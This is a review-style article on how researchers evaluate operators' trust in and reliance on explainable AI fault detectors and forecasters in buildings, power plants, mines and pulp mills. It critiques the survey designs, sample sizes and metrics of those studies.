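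An eye tracker shows whether an operator looked at the explanation and for how long. An explanation she never looked at can't have changed her decision, but she may also look at one without understanding or using it. Zhang and colleagues found that only two of 100 user studies of explainable systems had timed people's gaze on the explanations.

It may be more informative to record what operators check. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking whether people verify an AI's output. In a control room, operators could verify an alarm by opening the valve's trend chart or asking a field operator to read a gauge. If they agree with nearly every alarm and rarely check one, they may be relying on the detector too much, even if it has been right so far.

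Forward simulation tests whether people understand the detector. The researcher shows a person the explanation, usually with the input data, and asks them to predict the detector's output, which is hidden. Someone who understands what the detector responds to should be able to predict its mistakes as well as its correct results.

In forward simulation, operators predict a detector's output, but an expert can often do this without using the explanation. Suppose a detector is right in 90 of 100 cases. An operator who diagnoses every case correctly from her own knowledge of the plant will predict its output 90% of the time, even if she doesn't know how it works. If the researcher picks cases so that the detector is wrong in half of them, the same strategy succeeds only 50% of the time. *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of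 forward simulation with operators from a mine and a pulp mill, and recommends balancing the cases in this way. Even a perfect score would not show that an operator will overrule the detector when it is wrong.

### What studies measure in practice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. All 22 measured behaviour because the review excluded studies that did not. Its counts therefore show how researchers measure reliance when they observe it, but not how common studies that measure behaviour are.

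| Measure | Studies, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement | 8 |

At least nine of the studies also collected trust ratings. In the broader set of 100 studies that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, researchers mostly asked people what they thought of the explanations and seldom logged how people used them.

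Raees and Papangelis recommend that researchers use standard definitions of trust, reliance and appropriate reliance, and report each separately. They also want researchers to pay as much attention to under-reliance as to over-reliance, which matters particularly for fault detectors because many of their alarms can be false. They also recommend following people over time, since most experiments record one-off decisions, and testing people who know the task. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and none of the tasks listed in the review involved industrial equipment.

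### What a sound study of a fault detector needs

Studies need to include cases where the detector is wrong. If every alarm in a study is correct, an operator who accepts all of them without thinking gets a perfect score. The cases should include misses as well as false alarms. An operator also over-relies on the detector if they notice a column behaving oddly but drop the matter because no alarm has sounded, and researchers can't detect this in a study that shows only alarms.

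Researchers should also make some explanations wrong, independently of whether the alarm is correct. Pairing a true alarm with a chart that highlights the wrong sensor tests whether a bad explanation leads operators to reject good advice or inspect the wrong machine, while pairing a false alarm with a plausible chart tests whether the explanation makes operators more likely to believe the alarm. If wrong explanations appear only with false alarms, operators can learn to treat a strange chart as a sign of a false alarm, which may not work in the plant.

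Researchers should mainly compare how operators perform with and without explanations, using the same detector and the same cases. If a study compares an explained detector with no detector, any improvement may come from the alarms alone. Schemmer and colleagues made the right comparison, showing both groups the classifier's prediction but only one group the highlighted words that explained it. A third group with no detector is still useful because it shows how well operators perform unaided.

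Realistic fault rates are harder to arrange. If the detector in the earlier example scored one window a minute, it would raise about 14 alarms in an eight-hour shift, nine or ten of them false, and miss a fault about once every four shifts. Observing 20 misses would take more than 80 shifts, so experimenters usually include far more errors than people would normally see. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was 86% accurate overall, but they chose the test reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

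Researchers can partly correct for this by reporting relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately, then recalculating the expected number of correct decisions for the plant's own mix of cases, as in the 20-disagreement example. But the correction works only if people behave the same way when errors are rare. Participants who repeatedly notice the detector's errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work, while operators who see only an occasional miss may stop checking for misses. At least some sessions should therefore use realistic error rates, with long quiet periods and other alarms that also need attention.

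Participants should be operators who know the process, because their knowledge affects both their first judgement and their ability to spot a bad explanation. Few plants can spare many operators, so each one may have to judge many cases. One operator's results would not be enough, because in the 20-disagreement example a difference of two cases in each direction could easily be chance.

Finally, the study should record what happens after the operator accepts or rejects the alarm. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) warns that defining success as appropriate trust and reliance can be a trap when evaluating medical decision support. In a plant, an operator's reliance would count as appropriate if she correctly accepted an alarm about a fouled condenser, even if she then cut the feed too late to prevent a shutdown.

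## What did the chiller and air-handling studies show about engineers' trust?

Researchers who add explanations to fault detectors for buildings often say they want to gain engineers' trust. Buildings are a fairly safe place to test whether explanations do this, since a bad decision about a chiller usually wastes energy or makes people uncomfortable, while one in a chemical plant could hurt someone. The evidence so far consists of worked examples, one survey of seven engineers and a few interviews. It shows a good deal about what engineers want to see with an alarm, but very little about what they do after seeing it.

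### Six chillers in Singapore

*Explainable AI for Chiller Fault-Detection Systems: Gaining Human Trust* (Srinivasan, Arjunan and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known work on chillers and concerns a building in Singapore with six of them. The detector used XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. LIME then showed which readings supported the detector's output and which counted against it. The team applied this to scale building up in a condenser, a sensor disturbed by pulsations in the flow, and a false alarm.

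According to its abstract, the article examines use cases to investigate how explanations build trust, and later accounts describe it the same way. Belikov, Meas and colleagues report in *Explainable AI based Fault Detection and Diagnosis System for Air Handling Units* that the team validated the method on several real cases, and that it shortened fault detection and improved maintenance planning. Meas and colleagues add that the time saved was in manual fault detection. None of these descriptions mentions a trust questionnaire, the number of participants or a comparison with engineers who saw no explanation. On this evidence, the article uses examples to argue that explanations should earn trust, but it does not appear to have measured whether they did.

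### How an explanation can expose a false alarm

The false-alarm case is the most promising of the three because it suggests how an explanation could help an engineer reject a wrong alarm. *Explainable Incipient Fault Detection Systems for Photovoltaic Panels* (Sairam, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) gives a worked example that uses the same combination of XGBoost and LIME on solar panels. The researchers created faults in a string of 56 panels at an Indian university by shading some panels with paper and briefly short-circuiting lines within the string, so they knew when a fault was really present.

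In this kind of short circuit, the voltage stays high while the current and power fall. LIME reported the readings behind each alarm as ranges:

| | Current | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Real short circuit | below 7.44 A | below 1,112.52 W |
| False alarm | below 7.84 A | above 1,112.89 W |

The detector raised the false alarm because the current was low. But the explanation also showed that the power was too high for a short circuit, which Sairam and colleagues took as a sign that the load on the panels was fluctuating. An engineer who read the chart the same way would leave the panels alone.

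The same reasoning could work for a chiller if the detector reports scale in the condenser. Scale makes it harder for the chiller to get rid of heat, so condenser temperature and compressor power should both rise. If LIME shows that the alarm depends on an erratic flow reading, while temperature and power both count against a fault, the engineer has good reason to check the flow meter first.

This works only if some readings contradict the alarm and the engineer knows which ones to believe. Early faults can also produce mixed readings, because they have only begun to affect the equipment. A condenser with a thin layer of scale, for example, may have one reading that supports the alarm and two that don't. An engineer who dismissed every alarm with mixed evidence would avoid some false alarms but also miss some early faults, which these detectors are meant to catch.

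In the solar example, the ranges LIME gives for a real fault and a false alarm can overlap. LIME usually divides each reading into ranges based on the recorded data, so 1,112.89 W is the edge of a range and doesn't necessarily separate healthy panels from faulty ones. In a second example, where the detector also had to name the fault, Sairam and colleagues give the ranges for a real short circuit as a current below 7.84 A and power below 1,122.38 W. A string producing 7.8 A and 1,115 W would fit both that fault and the earlier false alarm.

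Sairam and colleagues also filtered out false alarms by using a physical model to estimate how much power the panels should be producing, then comparing that estimate with the detector's output. The explanation supplemented this check. No field engineers took part, so the example shows that the chart can contain the information needed to reject a false alarm, but not that an engineer would notice it.

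### Seven engineers and one air-handling unit

Meas and colleagues did ask engineers. They studied an air-handling unit in an Estonian shopping mall. The unit draws in outside air, heats or cools it, and blows it through the building. It first warms the incoming air with heat recovered from the outgoing air, and it should turn on its heating coil only when that isn't enough. The data cover February 2020 to March 2021, with readings every 15 minutes, and an engineer labelled the faults.

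The five faults were a broken fan-pressure sensor, a heat-recovery system that had stopped working, a leaking heating valve, a stuck cooling valve, and a cooling valve that the controller failed to open. The XGBoost detector used ten measurements and three values calculated from them. Its F1 score was 0.997, averaged over the five faults and normal operation. F1 combines the share of fault reports that are correct with the share of faults the detector finds, and a perfect score is 1. The detector made 25 errors on the test data, compared with 363 for logistic regression, a much simpler method.

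This score probably overstates how well the detector would work in use. Meas and colleagues randomly assigned 66% of the samples to training and 34% to testing. A fault that lasted an afternoon would produce a dozen or more similar samples, and some would almost certainly end up in each set. The test therefore mainly shows that the detector can recognise more of a fault episode it has already seen, which is easier than recognising a new one.

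Faults were also common, making up about 16% of the samples. For the leaking heating valve, the detector caught 98.2% of the faulty samples and wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the others. If only one sample in 1,000 contained a leak, about two out of three leak alarms would be false.

Seven engineers who work with heating and ventilation systems first rated the importance of four possible features of an explanation. From their ratings and comments, Meas and colleagues drew up a list of requirements:

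| Requirement | Priority |
|---|---|
| Show only the relevant variables | Critical |
| Show a short history of the fault | Important |
| Let the engineer choose additional variables | Important |
| Show how much each variable contributed | Optional |

SHAP calculates the last item, which had the lowest priority. Several engineers asked for information that SHAP can't provide. Two wanted to know what it would cost to leave the fault alone, one wanted to know how often the fault had happened before, and another wanted a healthy sample for comparison.

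The engineers then rated three displays: a standard SHAP plot for a single moment, a stacked SHAP plot covering several hours, and an adapted display. The adapted display plotted the actual measurements over several hours, shaded the period of the fault and labelled each variable with its percentage contribution. It included the variables with above-average SHAP values, plus others that engineers had selected or that were known to matter for that fault.

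| | Single-moment plot | Stacked plot | Adapted display |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fan-pressure sensor** | | | |
| Explains the fault, mean out of 5 | 3.00 | 2.71 | 3.71 |
| Explains the fault, median | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Satisfaction, mean out of 10 | 5.71 | 6.57 | 9.00 |
| **Leaking heating valve** | | | |
| Explains the fault, mean out of 5 | 3.14 | 2.28 | 4.71 |
| Explains the fault, median | 4 | 1 | 5 |
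| Satisfaction, mean out of 10 | 5.71 | 5.85 | 7.85 |

The adapted display had the highest ratings throughout, but the engineers did not all agree that it explained the fan-pressure sensor fault. The seven ratings had a mean of 3.71 and a median of 5, so four engineers must have strongly agreed, giving it a 5. The other three gave it only 6 points between them, so at least two of them must have disagreed, giving it a 1 or a 2.

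Its lead over the single-moment plot on this fault was only five points in total, which two people could account for. On the heating valve, the lead was 11 points, which is harder to attribute to one or two people.

The display for the heating valve also shows why engineers might have liked it. The controller had signaled the valve to close, but the air was still warming by about 6 °C as it passed the heating coil, which suggests a leak to an engineer. SHAP attributed 50.5% of the result to the temperature rise, 27.8% to the low speed of the heat-recovery system, and 0.0% to the valve position.

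The standard single-moment plot did not show the valve position. In *XAI-Based Fault Detection, Diagnosis and Monitoring Method for Air Handling Units*, the master's thesis behind the survey, Meas (2022) calls it crucial for confirming the fault. This is why the adapted display lets engineers add variables. One of the display's most persuasive pieces of evidence therefore came from engineering knowledge, and an engineer could have recognised the leak from the trends without knowing anything about the detector. The high rating may largely reflect a preference for a well-chosen trend chart over a SHAP plot. That is useful for designing a screen, but it is weak evidence about whether explaining the detector's reasoning increases trust.

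### What the survey asked

Meas's thesis includes the survey form, which showed the predicted fault and its probability above each plot. The questions covered how strongly the engineers agreed that the plot explained the fault and how satisfied they were with the plot, but not whether they trusted the detector or what they would do about the alarm.

The labelling engineer had marked both examples as real faults, and the form gave the correct diagnosis each time. The survey therefore couldn't test whether a display helped the engineers recognise a false alarm, although Meas and colleagues could have included some wrong diagnoses from the detector's 25 errors.

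Meas and colleagues conclude that the engineers were, on average, more confident in the diagnosis with the adapted display than with two standard SHAP plots. But the form had no question about this confidence, and the engineers never saw an alarm without an explanation. The results support the narrower conclusion that these seven engineers preferred the adapted display.

The survey's design may partly explain even that preference. The adapted display always came last, after the engineers had studied two other plots of the same fault. They had also helped to set the requirements. On the form that Meas reprints, they said how important it was to have the features that the adapted display was designed to provide, just before they rated the displays.

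At least one difference put the adapted display at a disadvantage. It showed fault probabilities of about 0.975, while the single-moment plots showed 1.00, and one engineer had said that 1.00 was more convincing than 0.97.

The form also had a mistake in its questions about the leaking heating valve, which still asked whether the plot explained a "fan pressure sensor malfunction". Most engineers evidently understood what was meant, because the adapted display's mean rating was 4.71. But anyone who took the question literally should have strongly disagreed, which may have lowered some of the other ratings.

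The discussion of the results doesn't entirely match the engineers' ratings. Meas and colleagues say that most engineers chose "Neutral" or "Somewhat Agree" for the two standard plots, but the stacked plot's medians were 2 and 1, so at least four of the seven disagreed that it explained the fault in each case.

Meas and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They had data from only one air-handling unit, which had few sensors and only one type of sensor fault. The data came from the Covid-19 period, when the mall was unusually empty at times and faults may have been more frequent than normal. They judged explanations only by user ratings, which can vary from person to person. Meas adds in the thesis that statistically meaningful results would require a larger group of engineers.

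### The engineers who questioned the display

Two engineers' comments are more informative than the average ratings, because they show how experts use an explanation to question an alarm.

One engineer said the display for the fan-pressure sensor had the weights in the wrong order. It gave 68.26% of the responsibility to the fan's speed and 12.9% to the pressure reading. The controller uses the pressure reading to set the fan speed. When the sensor failed, the reading fell from about 45 to 4 pascals, and the fan slowed from 75% to 30%. The engineer thought the pressure should count for more, which makes sense because the sensor had failed and the fan slowed as a result.

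If the explanation was faithful, this engineer had found a possible weakness in the detector. A detector that responds mainly to a slow fan might raise a false alarm when the fan slows for an ordinary reason, such as a change in the building's schedule. Another engineer wanted to see the previous day's readings to check whether the schedule could explain the drop.

Meas and colleagues say users will trust a model more if it gives the right weight to the right variables. But a developer could produce the expected order either by retraining the detector to rely more on the pressure or by changing the chart. Either change would probably please the engineers, but only retraining could make the detector more reliable.

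The engineer who asked about the schedule also doubted that the heating valve was leaking. The display seemed sufficient, but the system's design might have been the problem. If the temperature sensors weren't right before and after the heating coil, the air could have warmed in the long ducts between them, even with the valve fully closed.

It's hard to say whether this doubt was justified. Dismissing the alarm would have been under-reliance if the valve was leaking, but if the sensors were badly placed, the doubt was correct and the fault label was wrong. Meas and colleagues concede that, without certain sensors, they can't be completely sure what caused a fault, and that an explanation may not convince users.

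Belikov and colleagues relied on expert approval in a shorter paper about the same mall, which covered four faults instead of five. They report that a certified engineer confirmed the most important variables were correct. For the fan-pressure sensor, they name supply-fan pressure as the main contributor, but their table lists a SHAP value of 3.97 for it and 8.35 for return-fan speed.

The SHAP values also matched the expert's expectations only loosely for the heat-recovery fault. The expert listed four variables that should matter most, and Belikov and colleagues say the SHAP values confirmed this. Two of the four had values close to zero, −0.12 for the outdoor temperature and 0.06 for the speed of the heat-recovery system. The heating valve opening, which was not on the list, had a value of 1.59.

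Their reading has some support, because those two variables counted against a fault while the unit was healthy, with values of −3.37 and −1.39, but no longer did by the time of the fault. Still, if an expert can approve an explanation under such different readings of the numbers, that approval is weak evidence that the explanation is correct.

### Facility managers and energy engineers

In *How to Explain It to Facility Managers?*, Degen, Budnik and colleagues (2021) started with the people who would use a fault detector, whereas the mall survey was about how to display the results of a finished one. The researchers interviewed four facility managers about a building management system that reports problems, such as a faulty air conditioner, and their possible causes. They wanted to know whether the managers would expect different things from a system that used machine learning, whose results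 are uncertain, and one that used fixed rules.

All four managers wanted to see several possible explanations for each problem, each with a confidence level. They also wanted detailed information in the language of building technology, which Degen and colleagues call "outside-in content". A manager could then compare the explanations with their own experience and choose one.

Degen and colleagues suggest that managers will trust the system more when it assigns high confidence to an option that they find correct. If they find the option wrong, they can report the error so that the system can learn from it. This leaves out the case where a manager accepts a plausible but wrong option. The manager's trust would then grow for a bad reason, and if the system learned from that choice, it would learn the mistake.

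The confidence levels also need to be accurate. If a system gives 90% confidence to 100 diagnoses, about 90 of them should be right. The engineer in the mall survey who found 1.00 more convincing than 0.97 may or may not have been right to do so. A manager could check whether the confidence levels are accurate by keeping a record of the results, but not by looking at a single alarm.

Degen and colleagues describe their research as limited, and four interviews can't show how common these preferences are. Managers may also have little experience with the systems they were asked about. According to *Artificial Intelligence for HVAC Diagnostics*, learned methods account for nearly 70% of recent research papers on diagnosing faults in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, but most systems in use still follow rules. Researchers often criticise those rules for causing many false alarms. A rule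 always gives the same result for the same readings, which may make it seem more dependable than it is.

The following year, the team studied energy engineers, who maintain buildings and try to keep them comfortable at a reasonable cost. It asked whether one explanation could suit everyone and found that even within this one profession, people needed different explanations at different steps of their work. For example, an engineer deciding whether a chiller is faulty might want to see its recent temperatures, while one planning the repair might want to know which part to inspect.

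The findings led the team to propose that an explanation must be understandable and useful before engineers will trust it. This replaced the team's earlier expectation that engineers would have to trust an explanation before they could understand it, and understand it before they could act on it.

This fits the mall survey, where engineers preferred familiar measurements to SHAP plots and wanted to know what a fault would cost. But the team proposed the new order as a hypothesis to be tested. Even if the hypothesis is right, it describes how trust develops and doesn't show whether that trust is deserved.

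### Recent work on chillers and buildings

More recent research has improved the detectors and the tests of their explanations, but it doesn't necessarily involve the people who would use them. Chen, Rezgui and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-level interpretability in transfer learning-based chiller fault diagnosis*, studied how a detector trained under one set of operating conditions performs under another. Adapting it to the new conditions raised its accuracy there by 25% over unadapted versions.

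The researchers also compared three ways of attributing the detector's output to its inputs, including SHAP. All three consistently picked out variables that made physical sense for the fault, and the results held up over ten randomised trials. This check is more systematic than asking one expert to approve a chart. It also means an explanation is less likely to depend on which method the developer chose.

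But an explanation can make physical sense without being faithful to the model, and three methods can agree because they share a weakness. Chen and colleagues report accuracy and physically meaningful variables, but no measure of what engineers thought of the explanations.

Zech and colleagues (2026) come closer to everyday practice, having discussed recurring problems with facility managers, lighting engineers and other partners. They call explainability a prerequisite for adoption in buildings and recommend that people always be able to override the AI. They also distinguish the technical explanations that suit professionals from the simple dashboards and plain-language summaries that occupants need.

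They present these conclusions as reflections on experience and do not claim a formal empirical method. Their projects also concern AI that controls heating, ventilation and lighting, and people may want explanations from a controller for a different reason than from a fault detector. A facility manager who distrusts a controller can switch it off and see what happens to the temperature, but a manager who ignores a fault detector's alarm may not find out for months whether it was right, particularly if the fault is a leaking valve that wastes heat while the rooms stay comfortable.

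Neither study tested explained alarms on engineers, though other building studies from 2025 or 2026 may have. Researchers could reasonably start with the mall data if they first established independently whether each fault was real, since the engineer who suspected the ducts may have been right.

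## What do plant operators want from an explanation before they accept a detector?

Researchers have shown prototype explanations to a few dozen operators in power stations, mines and mills, mostly in interviews and short trials away from the running plant. Nearly all of this work comes from the EXPLAIN project, which ran from May 2022 to April 2025 with 15 partners in Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. In most of its trials with operators, researchers from ABB tested displays that they had helped to design. The results are mainly opinions about prototypes, so they are better evidence of acceptance than of reliance.

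### Five operators at Boxberg

Dix and colleagues built their anomaly dashboard for the 900-megawatt Unit Q at Boxberg in eastern Germany, one of Europe's largest power stations. A team of four or five operators runs the unit in shifts of 8 to 12 hours, and they consider a shift good when almost nothing happens.

In September 2023, the researchers showed the dashboard to a group of operators during a training day at the company's simulator, then interviewed five of them separately for about 15 minutes each. The five included control-room and field operators, with experience ranging from a few months to about 40 years. They rated eight elements of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful"). The table combines the two elements that dealt with alarms.

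| Element | Operators' response |
|---|---|
| History of anomaly scores | Very helpful |
| Similar past anomalies | Helpful, especially if someone had already investigated the earlier case |
| Each signal's contribution to the anomaly | Highest rating of all the explanations |
| Actual trend beside the expected one | Mostly "absolutely helpful" |
| Number and text of related alarms | Very to extremely useful |
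| Buttons to confirm an anomaly or object to it | Most concerns |
| Written notes on an anomaly | Helpful, but notes might conflict |

All five operators found the dashboard very helpful overall. Dix and colleagues had doubted whether the alarm list would add anything, since the control system already displays every alarm, but the operators said it would save them from searching for the relevant ones. They also liked the expected trend, because they currently have to look up a reading's normal limits in another part of the control system and make the comparison by hand.

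Dix and colleagues wanted the explanations to help operators decide whether an anomaly was real, but the operators valued the signal contributions mainly because these would show where to send a field operator. A chart of the contributions can help with one of these tasks but be of little use for the other. If a sensor drifts, for example, the chart may lead someone to the right sensor without showing that the process itself is healthy.

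The researchers didn't ask anyone to reject a false alarm or locate a known fault, so the ratings can't show whether the chart would have led people to the right place. Smearing could have led them to a healthy sensor instead.

*Erklärbare Künstliche Intelligenz für die Industrie* (2025), the final report from the EXPLAIN Project's German partners, makes the stronger claim that clear, interactive explanations significantly increase trust and efficiency. It bases this on experience with users, including those at the power company and a rolling mill. The Boxberg interviews can't support the claim, because the researchers measured neither trust nor efficiency and had no comparison group working without explanations.

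### Fourteen operators at a copper mine and a pulp mill

Signal contributions did less well in Swedish trials with eight control-room operators at a copper mine and six at a pulp mill. *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) and Brorsson and colleagues both describe these trials. The software made forecasts and did not detect faults, so the results apply only partly to fault detectors. At the mine, it forecast the result of flotation, which uses air bubbles to separate copper minerals from ground rock. At the mill, it forecast Kappa, a measure of how much lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres together, remains in the pulp.

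The dashboard showed the forecast, the accuracy of earlier forecasts, and a matrix of how much weight the model gave each sensor. Operators could also open each sensor's trend and see which moments had most influenced the forecast.

For safety reasons, the researchers held the sessions outside the control room, with one operator at a time. They asked the operator to explain aloud what each part of the dashboard meant. For the forward simulation, they covered a new forecast with paper and asked the operator to point to where it would be and say how far the value would rise or fall. They also interviewed the operators and had them fill in a five-point satisfaction questionnaire.

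Only four operators used the explanations to predict the hidden forecast, two of seven at the mill and two of six at the mine. (These group sizes don't match the six and eight operators that Brorsson and colleagues report elsewhere.) The others looked at the sensors they normally check and worked out for themselves where the process was heading. At the mill, all eight had trouble finding the information they needed because the dashboard left out sensors they normally use, a reason that emerged only after several follow-up questions.

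The interviews also revealed several misunderstandings:

| What the dashboard showed | How some operators understood it |
|---|---|
| Sensors that carried weight in the forecast | Causes of the predicted change |
| Ranges indicating how accurate past forecasts had been | Limits the process should stay within |
| A forecast | The output of a system that could adjust the process itself |

Most operators didn't understand the importance matrix at first glance. Some at the mill were puzzled that Kappa was an important input to a forecast of Kappa. This makes sense statistically, since a slow process will probably be close to its recent value an hour from now, but it doesn't help an operator decide what to adjust. Others understood the matrix but disagreed with how the model weighted the inputs.

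The matrix did help operators choose which sensors to look at first. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues conclude that feature importance alone is not enough and recommend combining it with other explanations, such as causal ones.

Their advice on trust is more questionable. They suggest that operators can judge a forecast better if the explanation features the variables operators consider essential, even when the model uses different ones. Operators do need to see those variables, but if the dashboard presents them as the reasons for the forecast, the explanation is unfaithful, and operators may trust the model because it seems to rely on the same variables they do. A safer design would show the operators' preferred variables as process data and keep the model's weights separate.

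### Why Boxberg was different

The operators at Boxberg wanted to locate a fault that had already occurred, and a list of the signals furthest from normal helps them do that fairly directly. In Sweden, the process might go wrong later, and operators wanted to know what to change. For that they needed to know the causes, and a sensor can be useful for forecasting without measuring a cause.

The percentages also had different meanings. At Boxberg, a signal's share reflected how far it was from its expected value, and an operator could check this by opening the trend. The Swedish model's weights described how much the model used each sensor, which operators couldn't check from the sensor's readings.

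The Boxberg operators also had the trends, past cases and alarms on the same screen as the chart. The Swedish operators, who normally plot several variables on one chart, had to find a sensor, memorise its value and scroll to the next sensor to compare the two.

Some of the difference may come from how the researchers asked their questions. At Boxberg, operators heard a presentation and then said how helpful each element was. In Sweden, operators had to explain the dashboard in their own words, which exposed misunderstandings that a helpfulness rating would probably have missed. The Boxberg operators may have had similar misunderstandings. The trials differed in too many ways to tell how much each difference mattered.

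### Searching for a similar day

A later EXPLAIN prototype started from how pulp-mill operators already solve problems. *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) reports on visits to ten operators at two Swedish mills. When a value drifts, these operators plot the related variables for up to the last eight hours. If that doesn't reveal the problem, they search weeks, months or even a year of records for a similar situation and see what worked then.

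The prototype automated part of this search. The ideal Kappa value was about 30, so the researchers set a target zone from 27 to 32. When the model forecast a value outside this zone, the screen showed the five most similar historical cases in which Kappa had been inside it. Operators could compare past and current sensor trends on one chart. A bar chart showed how much weight the model gave each sensor in the past and current cases.

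Five operators from one mill tried the prototype in February 2024. Four said that the feature importance chart and the historical cases together best helped them understand the forecast. For finding out what to adjust, three chose the historical cases alone and one chose both. All five rated their understanding of the feature importance chart 6 out of 7, and four gave the same score for the historical cases.

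These were the operators' own assessments, after they had worked through some questions with a researcher's help. The researchers also saw some operators rely mainly on the historical comparison, despite the stated preference for both explanations together. The prototype had wrong names and descriptions for some sensors, an error the researchers found too late to correct. They told participants to treat the screen as a mock-up, so the participants' attempts to diagnose a problem with it are weak evidence of how well they would do in the plant.

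Zhang, Methnani and colleagues call the historical cases counterfactuals, but acknowledge that the cases don't identify the smallest change that would produce the desired result. That makes them closer to case-based explanations. Suppose a similar day had a Kappa of 30 and a higher dose of alkali, one of the cooking chemicals. The dose may have kept Kappa on target, or the wood chips may have been drier that day. The operators seemed aware that other conditions could explain a result. They wanted to know when each case occurred, whether a value came from a sensor or the laboratory, and what else was happening at the time.

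### Letting operators correct the model

Operators often know things that the sensors don't record, so it makes sense to let them correct the model. Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025), in *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, designed a way to do this with 12 pulp-mill operators. They interviewed five in the control room, held workshops with six, and tested the resulting design with three who had not been involved before. (Two of the 12 must have taken part in both the interviews and the workshops.)

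The researchers first offered the operators simple ways to rate a forecast. Workshop participants thought they would soon lose interest, because rating would help the model but not help them run the process. They also disliked the idea of competing for points, though they wanted to see statistics on whether their feedback was improving the model.

The operators most liked the idea of a forecast they could experiment with. One operator who tested the design said, "today we guess a lot". An operator could drag a planned action onto the graph, such as a change in the H-factor, which combines cooking time and temperature in one number, or add something the model didn't know about, such as damp wood chips. The software would then redraw the forecast. The operator would see what might happen, and the developers would get a record of what she thought was affecting the process.

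The three operators tested this with a clickable prototype and made-up scenarios, so they could judge whether the feature was convenient but not whether its new forecasts were right. A model that has learned only from past operation may give wrong answers to "what if" questions. For example, raising the H-factor removes more lignin and lowers Kappa. But if operators have usually raised it when the wood was difficult to cook, high H-factors and high Kappa values may often appear together in the records. The model could then wrongly predict that raising the H-factor would increase Kappa.

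The design also lets operators choose among several models. Hashmati and colleagues expect operators to stop using inaccurate models, leaving the better ones in use. This could work for Kappa, since mill staff eventually learn the true value. It would be less reliable for fault alarms, because an operator who ignores an alarm may never learn whether it was right, and could come to favour a model that rarely raises one.

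The Boxberg operators worried that "chronic dissenters" might give feedback objecting to every anomaly. If the software learned from these objections, it would treat real faults as false alarms and stop showing them to anyone. They also expected operators to leave contradictory notes on the same anomaly, so someone would have to work out which to believe the next time it occurred.

Dissenters could be surprisingly hard to identify. In the earlier example of rare faults, an operator who dismissed every alarm was right about two times out of three, while a careful colleague would judge 80% of both true and false alarms correctly. The difference becomes obvious only when the true alarms are counted separately, because the dissenter gets every one of them wrong.

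Once the software hides a type of anomaly, operators also can't confirm later cases, so they lose the evidence that hiding them was a mistake. The plant would have to keep recording hidden anomalies and compare them with maintenance records to find out whether any were real.

The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook recommends filtering feedback, giving more weight to experienced operators, limiting some feedback to qualified people and having experts review it. Giving experience more weight would help when trainees misread an anomaly, but it would make matters worse if an experienced operator habitually dissented. Expert review seems safer, although it takes time from experts, who are usually in short supply. The guidebook also warns that retraining a complex model can take hours or days, so operators may not see their corrections take effect immediately.

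### Two participants and a nuclear plant's cooling water

Agarwal, Walker and colleagues (2022) at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, moved slightly from studying opinions towards studying behaviour. *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption* examines the system that pumps cooling water through a nuclear plant's condensers. Debris can foul the waterboxes that the water passes through and reduce the plant's output. Analysts who monitor the equipment have to decide when to recommend cleaning.

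Two participants each considered six scenarios. The screen showed a diagnosis of "healthy" or "waterbox fouling", a confidence level, and a ranking of the measurements behind the diagnosis. The participants could recommend maintenance or wait for more information.

| Diagnosis | Confidence | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Low, medium or high | Wait each time | Wait each time |
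| Fouling | Low (50–70%) | Wait | Wait |
| Fouling | Medium (71–90%) | Wait | Wait |
| Fouling | High (over 90%) | Wait | Maintenance |

The two participants recommended maintenance in only one of 12 decisions, although the model reported fouling in six. Both could follow how the model had reached its results, and this made them trust some diagnoses less. Some explanations gave high rankings to the temperatures of the pump motor's stator and bearings, which the participants thought had no value for diagnosing fouling.

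They may have been right to suspect at least one of these measurements. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the temperature of the motor's outboard bearing rises in summer and falls in winter, so a model could use it partly as a clue to the season. If so, the explanation was useful because it gave the participants a reason to doubt the model, even though it made them less willing to accept the model.

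Not all of the waiting should be called under-reliance, because the participants had no trend charts and nuclear staff are trained to check several sources before acting. Agarwal and colleagues concede that they had no realistic way to tell whether the decisions were correct, and that their measures did not really capture trust. Two participants are too few to estimate how often analysts would follow such a diagnosis.

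Both participants wanted trends on the same screen, and the expected motor current beside the actual one. The laboratory's later tool, VIPER, has trend charts that users can overlay, as well as plant logs that can show when an odd reading came from a planned change, such as someone switching off a pump. Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, also added language models that answer questions about a diagnosis. Colours in the text show how well an automatic check could support each statement. The team interviewed experts about the tool's usability, asked people at an industry event what they would need to trust it, and built several of their suggestions into the software.

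### The requests that recur

Operators at different sites made several similar requests. These are stated preferences, and none of the trials shows that meeting them leads operators to follow correct alarms and reject incorrect ones.

Operators want explanations in the plant's own vocabulary. The Boxberg chart labelled signals with codes from an industry standard, which experienced control-room operators can read but new field operators often can't. The developers added a tool to translate the codes, along with a short written summary of each anomaly. At the copper mine, the explanation included variables that existed only inside the model, such as an encoded day of the month, and operators couldn't see why those variables were there. Translation needs care, because a plain name for the wrong sensor is worse than a code that someone has to look up, and the German partners had trouble matching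 some of the Boxberg data to the codes unambiguously.

Operators also want an explanation to lead to an action. Boxberg's operators wanted to know where to send someone, or to find a logbook entry describing an earlier repair. The pulp-mill operators wanted to find an adjustment that had worked before. The building engineers who asked what it would cost to leave a fault alone wanted something similar.

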